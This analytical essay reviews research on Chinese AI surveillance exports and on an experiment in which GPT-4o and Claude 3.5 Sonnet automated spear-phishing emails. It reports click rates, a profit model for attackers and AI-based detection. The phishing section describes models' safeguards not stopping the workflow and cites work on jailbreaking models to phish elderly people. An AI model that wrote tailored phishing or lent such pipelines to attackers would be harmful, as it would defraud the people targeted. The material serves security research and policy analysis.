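The trade paper itself provides some support for this. The team compared regime type with 167 other traits of importing countries. Being an autocracy or weak democracy raises the likelihood of buying Chinese AI, relative to other Chinese technology, by 22 points. An above-median population raises it by 21.5 points, a large labour force by 24 and high energy production by 29, so Chinese firms may simply be going after big markets. Because the team tested each trait separately, the results do not show whether regime type still matters among countries of similar population.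 In another test, autocracies and weak democracies that invested little in their own AI were more likely to buy from China, which also suggests demand.

Carter and Carter studied 153 Huawei projects from 2000 to 2017, which spanned 64 countries and were worth about $1.6 billion. They found that the projects went to populous countries that wanted cheap telecoms, and that autocracies were no more likely to get one. Past Chinese aid did make a project more likely, unlike in the trade paper. But Huawei's projects are mostly communications networks, while the trade paper covers facial recognition from many firms.

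Greitens (2020) found that both "push" and "pull" factors influence the spread of Chinese surveillance technology. Countries of strategic importance to China are more likely to adopt it, but so are countries with high crime rates. *PRC Export of Surveillance and Security Technologies* (2024), a report for the International Republican Institute, a US pro-democracy organisation, judged that China does not appear to have a unified strategy to export repression. However, the report lists Chinese aims that the exports could serve, such as access to other countries' data through "back doors".

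Demand probably explains much of who buys, but the technology may still make a difference once it arrives. To measure that difference, Carter and Carter compared each country that received a Huawei project with a combination of countries that had received none, constructed to match the recipient's earlier record. In autocracies, digital surveillance, internet shutdowns, website filtering and arrests for online posts all rose after a Huawei project, relative to the comparison. They found none of these effects in democracies. General growth in digital infrastructure was not associated with more repression, so having more people online does not by itself explain the result. This is better evidence of an effect than the trade paper has, although the same pattern could appear if a government chose Huawei because it was already planning a crackdown.

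Gagliardone (2020) reached a different conclusion for Africa, finding that greater Chinese financing for communications had not led to more authoritarianism or wider adoption of a "Chinese model" of the internet. Averaging may explain part of the disagreement. If the technology worsens repression only in autocracies, a study that groups all recipients together could easily miss the effect. Gagliardone does accept that abuses have occurred and that Huawei and its rival ZTE sold safe-city systems in places with weak regulation.

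More recent research suggests that such abuse is common. In March 2026 the Institute of Development Studies in Britain published a survey of smart-city surveillance in 11 African countries, all of which had Chinese equipment. Nyabiage reports in *Chinese surveillance tech rolled out in Africa with ZTE, Hikvision and Huawei* that the researchers found governments had bought the systems for public safety but often used them against opposition politicians, peaceful dissidents and human rights activists. Tony Roberts, a co-author of the survey, blamed a lack of legal regulation and oversight.

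### Regulating the trade

The team argued for regulation before it had finished the paper. In *Exporting Autocracy via Trade in AI*, a short outline for Brookings, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2022) urged policymakers to think of AI trade as they do of trade in weapons and dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses), and called for international standards.

The Brookings paper of January 2023 develops this into an argument about externalities, which are harms to people outside a transaction. When a government buys a surveillance system, its citizens may lose civil liberties, though they have no part in the deal. The authors compare this harm to pollution. They see a second harm at the other end of the supply chain, where firms train their software on data that a state collected to repress people, and they compare this to making goods with child labour.

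The July 2024 Project Syndicate article repeats the case for tighter rules. The Taipei Times reprint (2024) adds that Kao contributed, though he is not named in the byline. It also includes a caution, missing from the site's summary, that imports and institutional decline are joint outcomes.

The two comparisons would lead to different rules. If the problem is tainted data, a regulator would ban the product for every customer, much as some countries ban goods made with forced labour. If the problem is how governments use the system, the rules should depend on the buyer and apply to every exporter. The evidence favours the second approach. Carter and Carter found harm in autocracies but not in democracies, and *Watching Huawei’s “Safe Cities”*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, stresses that a buyer's laws and institutions shape how it uses the technology.

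Rules of either kind would be hard to enforce. CSIS notes that competing vendors sell technology similar to Huawei's, so a government refused by one country can try another. Germany, for instance, has 124 smart-city deals in the trade data, second only to China's 158. Beraja and colleagues acknowledge that the rules would work only if countries could credibly commit to enforcing them. China, as the largest exporter, would have the most business to lose.

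Surveillance technology also flows into China. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, cites reports that the US company Oracle marketed intelligence tools to Chinese public security agencies as recently as 2018. Oracle denies this. The institute also cites the writer James Griffiths, who argues that US companies sold China network equipment that greatly strengthened its internet censorship. Controls aimed only at Chinese exports would not cover such sales.

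## An experiment with automated spear-phishing

The third study, *Evaluating large language models’ ability to automate spear phishing* by Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, is a randomised experiment that tested whether 2024 language models could run a phishing campaign from start to finish. The models could, and their emails got far more clicks than ordinary spam. But the study is too small to show that they matched human experts, and a much larger German trial found far lower click rates.

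### Design and results

The team recruited 101 volunteers through flyers and email lists at universities, and offered each a $5 gift card or donation. Volunteers gave their affiliation and field. The team told them to expect targeted marketing emails, but didn't say that the emails would imitate phishing or that it would count their clicks. Every link led to a harmless survey, and the team explained the deception afterwards.

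The automated system used OpenAI's GPT-4o to search the web for public information about each volunteer and write a profile, then used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write an email tailored to that profile. The models' safeguards did not prevent the study. People had written the general instructions beforehand, so "fully automated" refers to the work on each target.

The counts below for the four random groups follow from the paper's percentages.

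| Group | Email | Clicked | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | Adapted from real spam | 3 of 26 | 12% | 4–29% |
| Human expert | One text for the whole group | 13 of 24 | 54% | 35–72% |
| Automated | Written by AI for each person | 14 of 26 | 54% | 35–71% |
| Human-in-the-loop | Written by AI, checked by two authors | 14 of 25 | 56% | 37–73% |

In the human-in-the-loop group, the two authors changed the text of 48% of the emails, usually by only a word or two.

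The team judged 88% of the AI-written profiles to be accurate and useful. Another 8% had the right person but little information, and 4% described someone else. The team was grading its own system, and the sign-up details had made the right person easier to find. The team also compared the 88% with 25% for 2023, but the 25% is the share of AI-written *emails* that needed no changes. In 2024, that share was 71%.

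### What about 25 people per group can show

The automated emails beat the generic one by 42 percentage points, and the true gain is probably between 20 and 65 points. The comparison with experts is much less certain. The automated and expert emails had almost identical rates, but the data are also consistent with an advantage of about 27 points for either.

The groups differed in more than who wrote the email, so more volunteers would not have solved every problem. The "experts" were the authors themselves, who wrote a single invitation to apply for interdisciplinary research projects and sent it to all 24 people. Nobody tested how well an expert would do by writing to each person individually. The generic email advertised a workshop that cost money, so some of the 42 points may come from a better offer rather than better tailoring. The expert text contained little personal detail and did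 just as well. However, about 40% of the survey answers in the two AI groups mentioned personalisation as a reason for trusting the email, compared with about 20% in the expert group and none in the generic group.

A formatting mistake also affected the expert emails, which were the benchmark for the AI system. In 11 of the 24, the link extended over the rest of the message. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked (73%), compared with 5 of the 13 who got the intended version (38%). The authors point out that chance could explain the difference.

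The volunteers had signed up for tailored emails, so they roughly expected a message about their own field, which probably raised the click rates. Inattention may have lowered them. In the first version of the paper, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues report that only 60 of the 101 volunteers showed any activity after signing up. They suggest that the true rates could be higher among people who read their email. But they counted a click as activity, so dividing the clicks by 60 would exaggerate the rate.

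### A larger trial with lower rates

Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, ran a similar test on 7,741 employees of the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany. The click rate was 3.9% for generic emails, 10.0% for AI-personalised emails and 24.2% for human-personalised emails. A senior security researcher wrote the human-personalised emails to 100 people, spending seven minutes on each and using the same information as the AI. This is a fairer comparison of human and AI writing than the one in Kao's study.

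Czybik and colleagues overstate the effect of AI personalisation when they write that it "almost triples" the click rate. They could personalise emails only for staff with information online, while most of the generic emails went to staff without any, who clicked less often. Among staff with information online, a random sample of whom were sent generic emails, about 5.9% clicked on a generic email that reached them and 10.4% on an AI-personalised one, 1.8 times the rate.

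Automated emails got 54% in Kao's study and 10% in the German one. Chance cannot explain the gap, since even the bottom of the interval for Kao's study is 35%. The two studies used different models. The German team ran small open models on its own computers, both for privacy and to imitate a secretive attacker. These models had between 3 and 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and in a small side trial ChatGPT wrote better profiles than they did. The German system also had less information. It started from an email address and read only the first five search results, whereas Kao's team already knew each person's affiliation and field.

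The setting probably mattered at least as much. The Braunschweig staff had regular phishing training, and a week before the first emails the university warned them that a test was coming and told them to delete anything suspicious. They included administrators and technicians, who have less reason than a student to want a research post. The human-written emails give a rough idea of the setting's effect, since they got 54% in one study and 24% in the other, and the choice of AI model cannot explain any of that gap. Weaker models can explain the further drop in Braunschweig, from 24% for the human to 10% for the AI, because both had the same information and the same audience.

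More information about a target did not always make the AI's emails more effective. In Braunschweig, staff with little or a moderate amount of information online clicked on about 12% of the personalised emails, but those with the most clicked on only 6%. The models tended to paraphrase long profiles and drift away from the facts in them. Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, found a related pattern when they asked 180 working adults in the United States to rate phishing emails written by GPT-4o. The odds that people said they would click rose by 28% with each added level of workplace detail, but wrong or vague details made them suspicious. The participants knew the emails were fake, so the study measured stated intentions, not actual clicks.

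### Trials with newer models

Much stronger models have replaced GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the 54% may understate what an attacker could do now. Later human trials do not settle this. For *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers in California, 12 of whom (11%) clicked. This rate is not directly comparable with the 54%, because the emails came from templates rather than research into each person, and no group received human-written emails for comparison. The volunteers also knew they were in a study about emails and got up to three within a few days, which may have put them on guard.

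In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026) used AI models to write emails based on people's public Instagram posts. Raters found these emails less suspicious than real phishing emails, but the researchers didn't send them to the people whose posts they used. Neither study repeats the 2024 comparison between tailored AI emails, expert emails and spam.

### What an hour of phishing earns

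The journal article credits Kao with methodology, investigation and writing. It does not name who built the cost model, but this is the part closest to Kao's field. The model extends a standard approach in the economics of crime, in which people offend when it pays better than honest work:

Profit per hour = (m × p × q − C) ÷ t − w

Here *m* is the money from a successful attack, *p* is the share of recipients who click, and *q* is the conversion rate (the share of clicks that end in money for the attacker). *C* is the running cost of each email, *t* is the hours of human time each email requires, and *w* is the hourly wage the attacker gives up.

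In the middle case for an attacker in the United States, 53.8% of recipients click, 2.35% of clicks lead to a payout, and each payout is $136. The automated system earns 0.538 × 0.0235 × $136, or about $1.72 per email. Each email takes one minute of human time, so 60 emails bring in $103 an hour. Subtracting $3 in running costs and the average US wage of $34.55 leaves about $66. An expert who spends 30 minutes on each email sends only two an hour and ends up $31 worse off than in an ordinary job.

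The conversion rate is the model's weakest input. Heiding and colleagues found no credible estimate for phishing, so they used rates from legitimate marketing, which range from 0.6% for real estate to 7.9% for food and drink. In the US case, the automated system breaks even at about 0.85%, within that range. The model also leaves out the time needed to turn a click into money, and they accept that this probably makes phishing look more profitable than it is.

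The result is just as sensitive to the other inputs. If each automated email took two minutes instead of one, the $66 would fall to about $16. With the 10% click rate from Braunschweig, the US attacker would lose $18 an hour. An attacker who could otherwise earn only $2.25, the paper's figure for the global average wage, would still make about $14. AI phishing is therefore most likely to be profitable where wages are low.

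I think the treatment of the expert group is a bigger problem. The model counts 30 minutes of work for every expert email, although all 24 people received the same text. Dividing the 30 minutes across the group gives 75 seconds per email, which turns the expert's loss of $31 an hour into a profit of about $48. If the same text worked as well on 30 people, it would earn slightly more than the automated system.

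The authors reply that the text worked only because everyone in the study belonged to a university. They say it would probably fail in a company or a mixed population, and that each new group would need its own text. This is a good argument for AI when the targets have little in common, but it is weaker when an attacker picks one large university, where thousands of students might want a research position.

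According to the paper's abstract, AI makes large phishing campaigns up to 50 times more profitable. The claim first appeared, without a calculation, in the 2024 version. It likely comes from the case with the highest conversion rate and a Russian wage, where the automated system earns $338.60 an hour, about 55 times the expert's $6.10. For the journal version, Heiding and colleagues replaced the Russian wage with the lower global average, which reduces the multiple to 36. At the middle conversion rate it is about 80, because the expert barely makes a profit. The multiple also depends on the 30-minute charge. Per email, the automated system earns about $5.70 in the journal's high case and the expert about $4.70.

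An attacker must also build the system first, which the authors estimate would take 260 hours of an engineer's time, or $16,120. At the global average wage, the attacker would need about 2,800 targets to recover that cost with the highest conversion rate, 9,900 with the middle one and 46,000 with the lowest.

### Detection, and who gains first

The team also tested AI as a defence against phishing. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 363 phishing emails and 18 legitimate ones, and asked how likely each was to be suspicious. Claude flagged 97.25% of the phishing emails and none of the legitimate ones. The ten it missed were all ordinary phishing emails from existing collections. GPT-4o did far worse. It flagged only 15% of the AI-written emails from the experiment, and wrongly flagged two of the legitimate ones.

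Eighteen emails are too few to establish a false-alarm rate. Even with no errors among them, the true rate could be as high as about 18%. The authors cite an estimate that roughly 1% of all email is phishing, so wrongly flagging just 5% of legitimate mail would produce about five false alarms for every real attack. Rare threats cause the same problem in mass surveillance. The phishing sample was also narrow, since the team's own tool produced 301 of the 363 emails. The authors did not test the filter on emails written to evade it, leaving that for future work.

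Heiding and colleagues think attackers may gain first, because they can profit at once and quickly test and improve their messages, while an organisation that wants AI screening needs new infrastructure, new policies and its users' trust. But their own figures suggest screening is already affordable. It costs $3 to $9 per 1,000 emails, and even at the lowest conversion rate it pays for itself once phishing makes up 0.7% to 2.6% of mail, depending on the model. That calculation leaves out the cost of false alarms, so the case for defence also depends on those 18 legitimate emails.

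The authors have become less pessimistic. In 2024 they wrote that language models increase attackers' incentives "far more than they benefit defenders". By 2026 they had concluded that AI "neither dooms nor saves cybersecurity".

### How the 54% figure spread

Many people encountered the 54% figure through Microsoft. In a summary of its annual *Digital Defense Report*, published in October 2025, the company gave a 54% click-through rate for AI-automated phishing, "a 4.5× increase". SC Media's *Higher phishing success, profitability seen with AI emails* also cites the report's figures of 12% for conventional phishing and profits up to 50 times higher. All three numbers match the 2024 version of the study that Kao co-wrote. Microsoft therefore very likely took them from that study and not from its own data on customers' email, although this inference rests only on the matching numbers.

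Microsoft's figure probably describes 26 university volunteers, though readers may assume that a figure from Microsoft covers millions of inboxes. The comparison also changed as it spread. PC Gamer's *People are falling for AI phishing attempts 4.5x more often* compares them with "human ones" in its full headline. In the experiment, the AI's emails beat recycled spam by that margin and did as well as emails written by human experts.
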